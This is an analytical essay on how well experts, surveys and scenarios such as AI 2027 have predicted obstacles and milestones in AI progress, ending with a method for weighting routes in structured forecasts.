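Chip engineers could calculate how thin an insulating layer would become, but AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a neural network can't learn, so they rely much more on judgment. For *Deep limitations?* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts, who together named 40 limitations of deep learning. She traced their disagreements to five open questions. Three concern abstraction, generalization, and models that explain what a system observes. The other two are whether planning emerges from training and whether a system must intervene in the world to learn about cause and effect.

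In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Jess Whittlestone used these interviews to map milestones on the way to human-level AI. An arrow from one milestone to another meant that reaching the first should help with the second. A milestone with many outgoing arrows would be an early warning, like a canary in a coal mine. One such milestone was symbol-like representations (abstract concepts that a system can combine freely), which the map linked to grammar and mathematical reasoning. Another was flexible memory, which should help with continual learning. They offered the map to illustrate their method, and it contained no dates.

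Five years later, grammar is no longer a serious limitation, and mathematics is much less of one. In July 2025, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's advanced mathematics test, was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. Developers achieved this without first building symbol-like representations into their systems. Such representations may have formed inside the networks during training, but if so, nobody noticed them in time for them to serve as an early warning.

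The experts who expected planning to emerge from training were largely right, at least for problems whose answers a machine can check. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained with a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning. The developers rewarded correct answers without teaching any particular tactic, and the model learned to consider several approaches, reflect on its work and backtrack after mistakes. There has been much less progress on flexible memory.

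### Six dated claims

Lists of limitations are hard to score because they seldom state what would count as success. Claims with a date and exact wording are easier to judge. Two of the six claims below come from Steve Newman's *The AI Progress Paradox* (2023), an essay on why human-level AI could be further away than rapid progress suggests. Another is from *A Bear Case*, which Thane Ruthenis posted on LessWrong in March 2025. The warning about training text comes from *Will we run out of data?* (2022), by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI.

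| Who and when | Obstacle | Wording | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022 | Physical common sense from text | "it's never gonna learn about this" | Scale removed it |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Shortage of high-quality text | "exhausted soon; likely before 2026" | Bypassed |
| Newman, 2023 | Multi-step reasoning | "extended, creative, iterative thought processes" | A new technique removed it |
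| Ilya Sutskever, 2023 | Reliability | "It would be reliability" | Still stands |
| Newman, 2023 | Long-term memory | "somehow give them long-term memory" | Still stands |
| Ruthenis, 2025 | Reinforcement learning | "will not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification" | Mostly still stands |

Everyone knows that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move too. LeCun chose this as an example of something a language model could never learn. He believed that no text explains it, so even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would not know it. His prediction failed within about a year, when GPT-4 answered the question correctly. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of most of GPT-4's training data, so the model probably hadn't simply picked up the answer by reading about LeCun's example. GPT-4 had also gone through training on human feedback, but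 the main change from earlier models was scale. LeCun may still be right that text is a poor way to learn about the physical world. METR found much shorter time horizons on tasks where models had to operate a computer by sight.

The shortage of text was real, but its timing was uncertain. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues revised their estimate of when models would use up the public stock of human text to between 2026 and 2032, partly because they now counted more of the web as useful. By then developers had begun to produce their own training data. For example, a model can attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, a program keeps the solutions with correct answers, and the developers train the next model on them. This gets around the shortage in mathematics and programming, but it helps much less in subjects where no program can check the answers.

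Newman noticed that the tasks AI had mastered by 2023 were ones that a qualified person could do in a few minutes, in a single pass. Longer reasoning was difficult because mistakes accumulate. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't correct itself, its chance of getting all n steps right is p^n. At 95% per step, a 20-step argument succeeds only 36% of the time. If the model catches and repairs four out of five mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 99% per step and its chance of success to 82%.

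Training models to reason taught them to make such repairs. In 2023, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In late 2024, o1 answered about 70% correctly, roughly as well as people with doctorates in the relevant fields. Newman was right that the obstacle was real and that scaling the models of 2023 would not overcome it, but it lasted only about a year after he wrote.

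An interviewer asked Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, why language models might turn out to have little economic value. He thought that outcome very unlikely, but said that if he had to pick a reason, it would be reliability, since people would have to check every answer. His choice has held up well, because on OpenAI's own research tasks, agents have improved much more at long tasks than at doing short ones reliably.

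In 2025, Ruthenis thought reinforcement learning would turn language models into reliable tools for some fixed tasks without making them "meaningfully" better at work that is hard to check. The models' failure to design useful evaluations for METR mostly supports him. Early reasoning models did improve somewhat at legal reasoning, but the word "meaningfully" leaves some room for that. He also thought language models were still as bad at staying on course through long tasks as they had been at the time of GPT-3.5. The growth in the time horizons METR measures shows he was wrong, at least in software.

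### Continual learning

Newman also knew of no argument that more parameters and training data would let language models remember what they had done. Retaining what is learned in use is called continual learning. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, so whatever the model works out during one job is lost unless somebody records it. They can't simply keep training it on each day's work, because a network that learns new material tends to lose some of what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

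Developers can work around the problem by having a model keep written notes, giving it long documents to read before it starts, or releasing an updated model every few months. But notes preserve facts better than skills, and an update for everyone doesn't teach the model how one office works. Researchers are also trying to solve the problem directly. In November 2025, a group at Google presented Nested Learning, a method in which some parts of a network change quickly and others slowly, but they tested it on models far smaller than commercial ones.

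Of the three obstacles that remain, this one has the weakest measurements behind it, and the most recent evidence that it still matters is indirect. Newman observed that the tasks AI had mastered were ones a company could give a new hire in the first five minutes on the job. METR's testers were also new to each task, and employees who already know the code work faster. A model that can't learn on the job misses most of that advantage, which may help explain why AI completes much shorter tasks inside OpenAI than on METR's benchmark. The gap has other causes too, and good notes might let models work around the obstacle before anybody solves it.

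### Why the record flatters experts

Scale alone removed only one of the six obstacles in the table, but five out of six is not a reliable estimate of how often experts are right, because the claims are not a random sample. All of them were prominent or unusually clear, and most obstacles that experts name are neither. The more recent claims have also had less time to fail. Both claims from 2022 have lost much of their force, while the one from 2025 mostly stands, but this would probably be true even if experts had become no better at spotting obstacles.

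People also remember warnings that came true. Dennard's 1974 remark about leakage now looks prophetic because leakage did become a problem, but people have forgotten many other warnings about chips. In its final roadmap, ITRS complained that publications had announced the end of Moore's law every five to ten years since the 1980s, according to HPCwire. The same roadmap predicted that shrinking transistors would become uneconomical in 2021, but manufacturers have introduced denser chips since then, at rising cost.

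Vague wording makes it easier to claim a success. Ruthenis wrote that he mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but that it might take years. Almost any outcome would fit one half of that sentence, so he deserves little credit for it, although he was open about his doubts and said that his other predictions might fail if AI solved mathematics.

Naming many obstacles at once has a similar effect. Suppose a group names 40 limitations, each with only a 5% chance of becoming a serious obstacle, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is

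1 − 0.95^40 = 87%

even though on average 38 of the 40 would not matter. Cremer's experts did nothing wrong by naming so many, since she had asked them what the limitations were. But later readers can easily pick out the few that match what happened. A proper score would need the share of named obstacles that turned out to matter, and also the share of important obstacles that somebody had named in advance.

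Hindsight is also a problem. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020) distinguishes describing how a technology progressed from asking what a forecaster could have predicted at the time. Later data shows that transatlantic steamship crossing times improved linearly, but when the airplane arrived, people could reasonably have believed that the improvement was exponential. Similarly, it is easy today to say that multi-step reasoning was the important obstacle of 2023, but at the time it was one of many obstacles that experts named.

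### Obstacles that appear later

Newman mainly argues that people discover some obstacles only after they overcome earlier ones. Engineers had to build cars that stayed in their lane before they could learn how the cars reacted to debris on the road. The cars then had to drive many miles before they encountered fire hoses and police directing traffic. By 2023, driverless cars had covered millions of miles, and engineers were still finding new problems. Protesters stopped some cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods, and one car drove into wet concrete.

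Cancer research went through something similar. Researchers first needed drugs that could attack cancer cells at all. They then found that a drug that worked for one patient failed for another, because cancer is many diseases. Progress made the task look larger, which is why Newman thinks forecasts based on current abilities tend to be too optimistic.

A simple model shows how far off a forecaster could be. Suppose that each time researchers remove an obstacle, another of the same size appears with probability r. The expected number of obstacles, including the one now in view, is

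1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

If r is 0.8, the expected number of obstacles is five. Someone who counts only the visible obstacle will expect the work to take a fifth as long as it does on average. If a new obstacle appears after the first is overcome, the expected number remaining is five again, so the researchers would seem no closer to finishing than when they started.

AI training has followed this pattern to some extent. When developers ran short of good text, they began to train models on solutions that a machine had checked. This worked so well in mathematics and programming that tasks without checkable answers became the next obstacle. In 2019, when GPT-2 could barely stay on topic for a few paragraphs, hardly anyone would have listed checking answers among the main problems of language models.

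But a milestone that keeps slipping can still be reached. Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities. Newman also notes that people can overestimate what a task requires. Early computer scientists thought a machine would have to master thinking to play chess, and it didn't. A forecaster who names an obstacle therefore has to allow for further obstacles, and for the chance that the milestone can be reached without overcoming the one named.

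### What an obstacle says about timing

Forecasters can often estimate when an obstacle will begin to matter. Suppose developers use one-twentieth of the available text today and multiply the amount they use by 2.5 each year. They will run out after

ln(20) / ln(2.5) = 3.3 years

If the stock of text is really twice as large, it will run out only nine months later, because the amount used grows exponentially. Such dates can be fairly accurate even when the estimates behind them are rough. The roadmaps were best at predicting problems like gate leakage, where a steady trend was approaching a physical limit.

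The date of a solution is much harder to predict, and knowing the obstacle helps little. Trials showed Bessemer that he needed a better metal, and he applied for a patent on one within three weeks. James Watt had to search much longer for a way to bore a cylinder accurately enough for his steam engine. Researchers worked on new insulating layers for about a decade before Intel sold a chip that used one. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, Rosenberg notes that innovating firms have failed often throughout history, so even a large effort to remove an obstacle may fail.

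Forecasters do better when a solution already exists somewhere else. The first transatlantic telegraph cable worked extremely badly, and the second was an enormous improvement that a trend line would not have predicted. But Korzekwa points out that the second cable performed about as well as other good cables of its time. Forecasters only had to estimate how soon somebody would fund and lay a normal cable across the Atlantic. Human brains show that continual learning is possible, but engineers do not yet have a working machine to copy.

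## How dated forecasts and full scenarios of AI have fared

Surveys ask experts when AI will reach particular milestones, and enough of those dates have now passed to judge the answers. Much of two detailed scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, can also now be checked against events. He wrote the first alone in 2021 and published the second, AI 2027, with four co-authors in April 2025. Scenarios have to fit together milestones that surveys treat separately.

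### The surveys of 2016 and 2022

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI experts when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal. Alexander graded the answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023, using the experts' median date for each milestone.

His table lists 11 milestones as reached. Five of them arrived within a year of the median date, and six arrived four or five years early. Another six were due by the end of 2023 and had not arrived, so the experts showed no clear bias toward optimism or pessimism. Only one milestone fell outside the experts' ranges. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by the end of 2023, and it had not.

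Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and this time the forecasts were poor. Alexander counts nine milestones that came earlier than the new median dates and none that came later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some had happened before the survey began, including a program's defeat of champion poker players in 2019, for which the median date was 2027. ChatGPT, released three months after the survey closed, met five more milestones that the respondents had placed four to ten years away.

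| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Reached by June 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write a simple sorting program in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | No |
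| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | No |
| Match the top students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | No |

The experts probably hadn't become worse at forecasting between the two surveys. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and in 2022, 16 were exactly five years away. These look like round numbers that people give when a task seems hard but not impossible. Alexander suggests something similar, and finds that the typical date moved back by three years in the six years between the surveys. If a milestone arrives in 2023, someone who always answers "six years" will have been off by one year in 2016 and by five years in 2022.

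The experts were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. In the 2022 survey, the correlation between the expected and actual orders was between 0.1 and 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The experts expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first.

Later events have made the experts' predicted order look even worse. In 2016, they placed folding laundry about 30 years before the Putnam math contest (2051) and 45 years before proving publishable theorems (2066). AI has since won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems. Nobody seems to have graded the survey's mathematics milestones against these results, but both dates now look decades too late. Meanwhile, in a November interview summarized by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil expected robots to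 fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

### Counting milestones

*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) tested such forecasts differently, by adding up their probabilities. If forecasters give each of ten milestones a 20% chance of arriving by a certain date, two should arrive on average. This method avoids judging a forecast on one near miss.

Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 survey that 3.92 milestones should have been reached by January 2022, and counted two. Their own 2019 survey, with 296 researchers in the forecasting analysis, implied 1.65 further milestones by the same date, and one was reached. Progress was slower than expected in both cases, but the test was too weak to show that the experts were wrong. The 95% interval for the 2016 survey ran from one milestone to seven, so almost any plausible result would have fallen within it. In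 addition, the 2016 respondents were predicting when a well-funded laboratory could reach a milestone if it chose to, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted only milestones that somebody had publicly reached.

One of Zhang and colleagues' two milestones was beating professional testers on all Atari games, which they credit to DeepMind's Agent57 in March 2020. Three years later, Alexander's table still marked it as unreached. He also lists three milestones as reached in 2021 that Zhang and colleagues don't count. So even people who agree on the wording of a milestone can disagree about whether AI has met it.

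Two analyses of the same survey can also give different dates for its forecast. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each respondent's answers before combining them, which put the 2016 survey's forecast for the poker milestone in mid-2021, two years too late. Alexander's table gives 2019, the correct year. For a novel that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list, the same survey's forecast is 2046 in Alexander's table and 2059 by Zhang and colleagues' method.

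Being close to an event didn't make forecasts much more accurate. Only five or six months before DeepMind announced the Atari milestone, respondents to the 2019 survey predicted it for 2024. Dates far in the future also moved a lot between surveys for no obvious reason. In the 2019 survey, the date for the bestselling novel was 25 years earlier than before, and the date for the Putnam contest was 29 years earlier. The date for human-level AI hardly changed, from 2058 to 2060, although one would expect a machine that can do almost everything to depend on some of these milestones.

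### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid some of these arguments because the result is a number. In a public survey on AI in 2025, forecasters predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software bugs, would reach 88% by the end of the year. It reached 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two.

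Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much after overshooting in this way. It also finds that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But a person can expect benchmarks to rise quickly and still think human-level AI is far away, because benchmarks leave out so much of real work. Benchmark results alone can't settle this kind of disagreement, which Epoch AI describes as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, and Mechanize, the company that Erdil co-founded.

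The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters every few months. The panel predicted that AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, but it scored 33%. That forecast was too low, while the 2025 survey's forecast for SWE-bench was too high, so shifting all predictions in the same direction would not correct both. Neither case tests whether forecasters can predict the order in which milestones arrive.

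In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The panel's forecast of METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026 is still open, and METR's switch to longer tasks in November will make it harder to score.

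### Kokotajlo's first scenario

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo predicted the next five years of AI, year by year, in a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes the post as almost entirely right but lists three mistakes. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in propaganda written by AI, which did not occur.

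Kokotajlo got the events right in the first two cases but dated them one and a half to three years too late. A survey respondent with the same timing errors would have looked no better than the experts Grace surveyed. Readers were impressed instead by his overall picture, in which chatbots, expensive training runs and export controls were parts of one development.

There are reasons to discount this success. Scott Alexander, who wrote the favorable review, is also a co-author of AI 2027. As with warnings about obstacles, people mostly remember the scenarios that did well. It is also unclear how much of the scenario would have seemed obvious to the few people who followed large language models closely in 2021. If they would have predicted much the same thing, the credit belongs more to their shared view of AI than to the scenario. Even so, that view proved much more accurate than the one most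 people held at the time.

### How AI 2027 was written

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which builds AI systems that speed up its research. The company automates programming in early 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, one in which the companies race on and another in which they slow down.

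The dates rest partly on quantitative models, including one that extends METR's time horizon to the point where AI can replace a company's programmers. The authors wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to the middle of 2025 and then asking what would follow. They then discarded the finished draft and repeated the process. They also drew on expert feedback and on wargames, in which people play the companies and governments involved.

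The title of AI 2027 is easy to misunderstand. Its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when the distribution has a long tail of later dates. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, no other year more than 12%, and all the years after 2028 a combined 60%, then 2027 is the most likely year but the median falls after 2028.

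FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the timelines model, thought AI would take about three times as long to outperform the best programmers as the other forecasters expected. The story follows a single path, so it leaves out this disagreement.

### The grades so far

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). It calculated how fast each measure had moved relative to the scenario, and estimated that overall progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace.

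The results behind that average varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, a gain about a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, whereas the scenario predicted that a company would reach that valuation in June.

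The result also depends on how the predictions are weighted. If each one counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The authors averaged by category instead because they consider computing power less informative about AI's abilities. Other choices would also be reasonable.

Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions for 2025 came true. Companies advertised AI agents as personal assistants, but the products struggled to find users. Specialized programming agents did much better. Within months of its launch, Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their safeguards against help with biological weapons. The scenario's main error was giving the fictional company OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals. Its authors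 put the real lead among American companies at two months at most.

Some of the successes were easy. The authors admit that their account of how companies train models to follow a written list of principles was already true when they published it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* says nobody can grade the scenario's claims about whether AI systems are truly honest, because there is no measure of honesty.

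In August the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a typical figure. The update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the large miss on SWE-bench, along with some predictions about computing power, which may explain part of the increase. It also judged that the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The chapter on mid-2026 had not, because China hadn't merged its AI projects into a national effort and the American companies hadn't secured themselves against criminal hackers as well as OpenBrain does in the scenario.

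By November the measures gave opposite results. At the scenario's speed, METR's 80% time horizon should reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026. The leading models had a 50% horizon of about one working week in November, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Going from one week to three takes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the recent rate of one doubling every four months. On this measure, progress is at least half a year behind the scenario.

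But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude that reality is five months ahead of the scenario on how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure that drives the story. They infer from METR's investigation at Anthropic that AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. This had been one of the slowest measures in both earlier gradings, which relied on scarce data and employees' own estimates. The new figure comes from only one company, which redacted much of the evidence.

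The result was also unlikely under the authors' current model. In August, even its most aggressive version implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the authors then moved their forecasts for an AI system that can replace a company's human researchers to 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given such a system only an even chance of arriving before 2029. During 2025, the authors had moved their forecasts later.

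Other forecasters reacted less strongly. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at under 50%, and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the expected outcome. He also thinks most of the evidence was available months earlier. Patel reports that in a discussion two weeks after the update, Kokotajlo put the chance of a rapid takeoff to AI better than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, while Erdil put it at about 20%. Twenty months of checking AI 2027 against events had not brought the two much closer to agreement on takeoff, the most important part of the scenario.

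### A curve that reaches infinity

Soon after AI 2027 appeared, the blogger titotal published a long critique of the timelines model behind it. The main target was the assumption that METR's time horizon might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking about 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the time needed for n doublings is

D × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = 10D × (1 − 0.9^n)

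As n grows, this approaches 10D. With a first doubling of five months, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, wherever it starts.

The starting point and the target therefore matter much less than they should. Ten doublings take about 33 months on this curve and 20 take about 44, so a target a thousand times higher adds only 11 months, compared with 50 on an ordinary exponential. The 10% reduction in each doubling time matters a great deal. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead, the curve reaches infinity after 100 months rather than 50. Six years of METR's data are hardly enough to tell the two rates apart.

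The forecasters defended the upward curve by arguing that the trend must bend eventually, because an AI system that could do any task a person can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. This is a good reason to expect faster growth at some point, but not to expect it to begin now or at any particular rate. They also accepted several corrections, including that the curve in a graph they had shared did not match their model. That mistake still affects how the forecast is graded, because in early 2026 METR's 80% horizon was moving at 1.04 times the pace of the model's own curve but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph's curve.

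*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that relying on time horizons, though serviceable, has "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what horizon an automated programmer would need. Its authors now give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programming, and some weight to company revenue. Lifland also notes that he never fully trusted the original model, which gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman programmer. He chose 2030 because he expected the model to contain unknown errors.

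An earlier forecast failed in a similar way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when companies could afford enough computation to train an AI system as capable as a person, and got a median of 2052. Two years later she moved it to 2040. In a retrospective quoted in the same LessWrong discussion of the grades, Scott Alexander found that she was close on spending and on the price of computation. Her forecast failed because of one number. She assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over ten years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 14 and the second by 59,000.

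### The conjunction argument

The most common objection to scenarios applies even if every model behind them is sound. The chances of a story's parts multiply, as with the invented sentence about 2029 earlier. For ten independent steps at 80% each, the chance of the whole story is

0.8^10 = 10.7%

Readers tend to misjudge how likely a detailed scenario is, because detail makes a story easier to believe. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although both events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

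Defenders of scenarios reply that the steps are not independent. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI progress is fast, in which case each of the ten steps has a 98% chance, and a 25% chance that it is slow, in which case each has only a 26% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall. But the chance that all ten happen is now

0.75 × 0.98^10 + 0.25 × 0.26^10 = 61%

This answers a critic who multiplies the separate probabilities of the steps. But if the 80% for each step already assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the product is exact however closely the steps are connected, and the story has an 11% chance. Scenario writers need to state which kind of probability they mean, and few do.

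A better reply is that the main outcome doesn't need every step. If automated AI research requires only three of the ten steps, its chance is 0.8³, or 51%, even if the steps are independent. AI 2027, for example, described China merging its AI projects in the middle of 2026. That did not happen, so the story as written is false, but the automation of programming continued because it never depended on what China did.

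The authors accept that their exact story is unlikely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that a vague forecast is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people a specific hypothesis to examine, even if it is improbable. The authors tried to make the scenario as plausible as possible at their chosen level of detail.

The scenario's detail also exposed a mistake that would have gone unnoticed in a vaguer forecast. The scenario included a figure for how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. A few months later, METR published an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly when they could use AI tools. The AI Futures Project then concluded that its figure had been too high, and its revised estimate was that the speedup didn't reach that level until the end of 2025.

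However, the way the authors learn from the grades makes the scenario hard to refute. If events are roughly on track, they shift the scenario's remaining dates to fit the observed pace. In August, a pace of 75% implied an automated programmer in mid-2027, and a pace of 60% implied early 2028. A slow year can therefore only delay the scenario. The method also allows for events to take a different course, but the authors haven't said how large a departure would count. They didn't count the missing Chinese project or the much closer race between companies.

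### Assumptions about history

In *Making AI Inevitable*, written before AI 2027 appeared, Fisher and Severini (2025) criticize long-range AI forecasts in general. In their view, people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree less about the technology than about history. Believing that human-level AI is coming soon requires assuming that intelligence without biology is possible and recognizable, that past patterns of change will hold in the future, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Technical knowledge of today's systems can't establish any of these assumptions.

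Their examples show how badly such assumptions can go wrong. Around 1904 the historian Henry Adams took the growth of coal output as a model for all technology, and later extended it to human thought. He predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In the inventor Ray Kurzweil's version of the layered model, each S-curve is steeper than the last, and he traces the resulting exponential back to the Big Bang.

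Skeptics have made the same kind of mistake. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a persistent critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72% of the population. In the United States it is now around 92%. Fisher and Severini point out that S-curves suit quantities with a natural maximum, such as percentages, but that applying them to all of history assumes what it is meant to prove.

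They also distrust surveys as a neutral basis for forecasts, because people who think human-level AI is a serious prospect are more likely to answer questions about it. In the poll they examine, 31% of those asked replied. The surveys by Grace and by Zhang and colleagues had lower response rates, between 17% and 21%, although Zhang and colleagues checked their respondents for signs of bias and found little cause for concern.

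The argument is strong against some parts of AI 2027 and weak against others. The chapters on 2025 and 2026 required only that existing trends continue for a few more years, and readers can check them without any view of history. AI 2027 also gives probabilities, so it doesn't claim that the outcome is inevitable, which Fisher and Severini consider the hardest position to defend.

The takeoff in 2027 is more open to doubt. It requires AI systems to solve research problems faster than new ones appear, and in most fields new problems have appeared faster than researchers could solve them. Fisher and Severini cite a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. AI could reverse this trend by adding a vast number of researchers, but no earlier technology has reversed it. The scenario's good record on chatbots, programming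 agents and revenue is therefore only indirect evidence about its final year.

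## How to structure a forecast of the next milestone

Kokotajlo put the chance of a rapid takeoff before 2029 at more than 50%, and Erdil put it at about 20%. These two numbers don't show where the disagreement comes from, or what would change either man's mind. A forecaster can show both by listing the possible routes to a milestone, giving each route a weight, and estimating the milestone's chance on each one. The forecaster also names indicators in advance, which are observations that are more likely on one route than on another. A forecast in this form expresses structured uncertainty. If the routes don't overlap and together cover every case, the overall probability is

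P(milestone) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

where each w is the weight of a route and each p is a conditional forecast, the chance of the milestone if that route is the real one.

A single date, such as 2034, leaves out how unsure the forecaster is. A bare probability includes the uncertainty but not the reasons for it. Suppose Ana and Ben both give a milestone a 47% chance. Ana's estimate is the same whichever method turns out to matter, while Ben's is 70% if present methods are enough and much lower if they aren't. If present methods then stop improving, only Ben has to lower his forecast. A set of scenarios without weights describes several routes but gives no overall probability, so almost any outcome is compatible with it.

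### Stating the milestone

Forecasters need a milestone that people can check. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a poor choice because two people can give the same date for it and expect very different machines. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the term has no standard test and suggests specific capabilities or effects of AI as alternatives. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that can do "most economically valuable work", but Sarma and colleagues point out that this leaves open which tasks count and how many make up "most". They also describe a definition based on ten areas of human cognition, under which GPT-5 scores 57%.

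Forecasts have done better when the target was a number. In a 1995 textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Forecasting AI Progress: A Research Agenda* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) suggests that most other AI forecasts may have failed because their targets were much less specific.

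The forecaster also has to specify which stage of development counts. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is used in products and when it affects the economy. These stages can be far apart. For example, productivity gains from electricity in American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

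*Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* recommends using specific capabilities on the path to human-level AI as milestones, because they can give early warning. Continual learning is one such capability, since it remains an obstacle. An example milestone is that, by the end of 2028, an AI system learns from three months of work at a firm as well as a new employee does.

This still needs a test. Suppose 20 firms each start an employee and an AI system in the same job on the same day. Both do a set of tasks in the first week and a similar set after three months. Judges grade the work without knowing who did it. The AI system passes if it improves at least as much as the employee in at least half of the firms. The firms also give the final tasks to a fresh copy of the same AI model, to check that the system learned on the job and didn't just receive an update from its developer.

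The rules must also specify whether written notes count as learning. If they do, the milestone is easier to reach, and developers may not need a new method. Two forecasters who disagree about its probability may simply have made different assumptions about notes.

### Listing and weighting the routes

A route describes what still has to happen before the milestone arrives, including the obstacle to overcome. In the example, developers might succeed by extending present methods, if they can get a model's written notes to preserve skills as well as facts. They might instead need one new technique, such as a way to train a model on each day's work without erasing what it already knows. Or they might need several new techniques, for instance if the system also has to judge its own work in jobs where no program can check the answers.

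Published disagreements are a good source of routes. Sarma and colleagues sort expert views on AGI into three groups, which they call archetypes:

| Archetype | Main belief | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalists | Present designs are enough, given more computation and AI-assisted research | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm shift advocates | Deep learning is a sound basis but needs new ideas | AGI from the mid-2030s to the 2050s or later |
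| Economic skeptics | AI may advance quickly, but the economy will adopt it slowly | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

Language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote most of the RAND report's text. Human researchers directed, checked and revised it, verifying every reference and catching errors such as citations of papers that don't exist. The archetypes are therefore a guide to published opinion rather than new evidence about AI.

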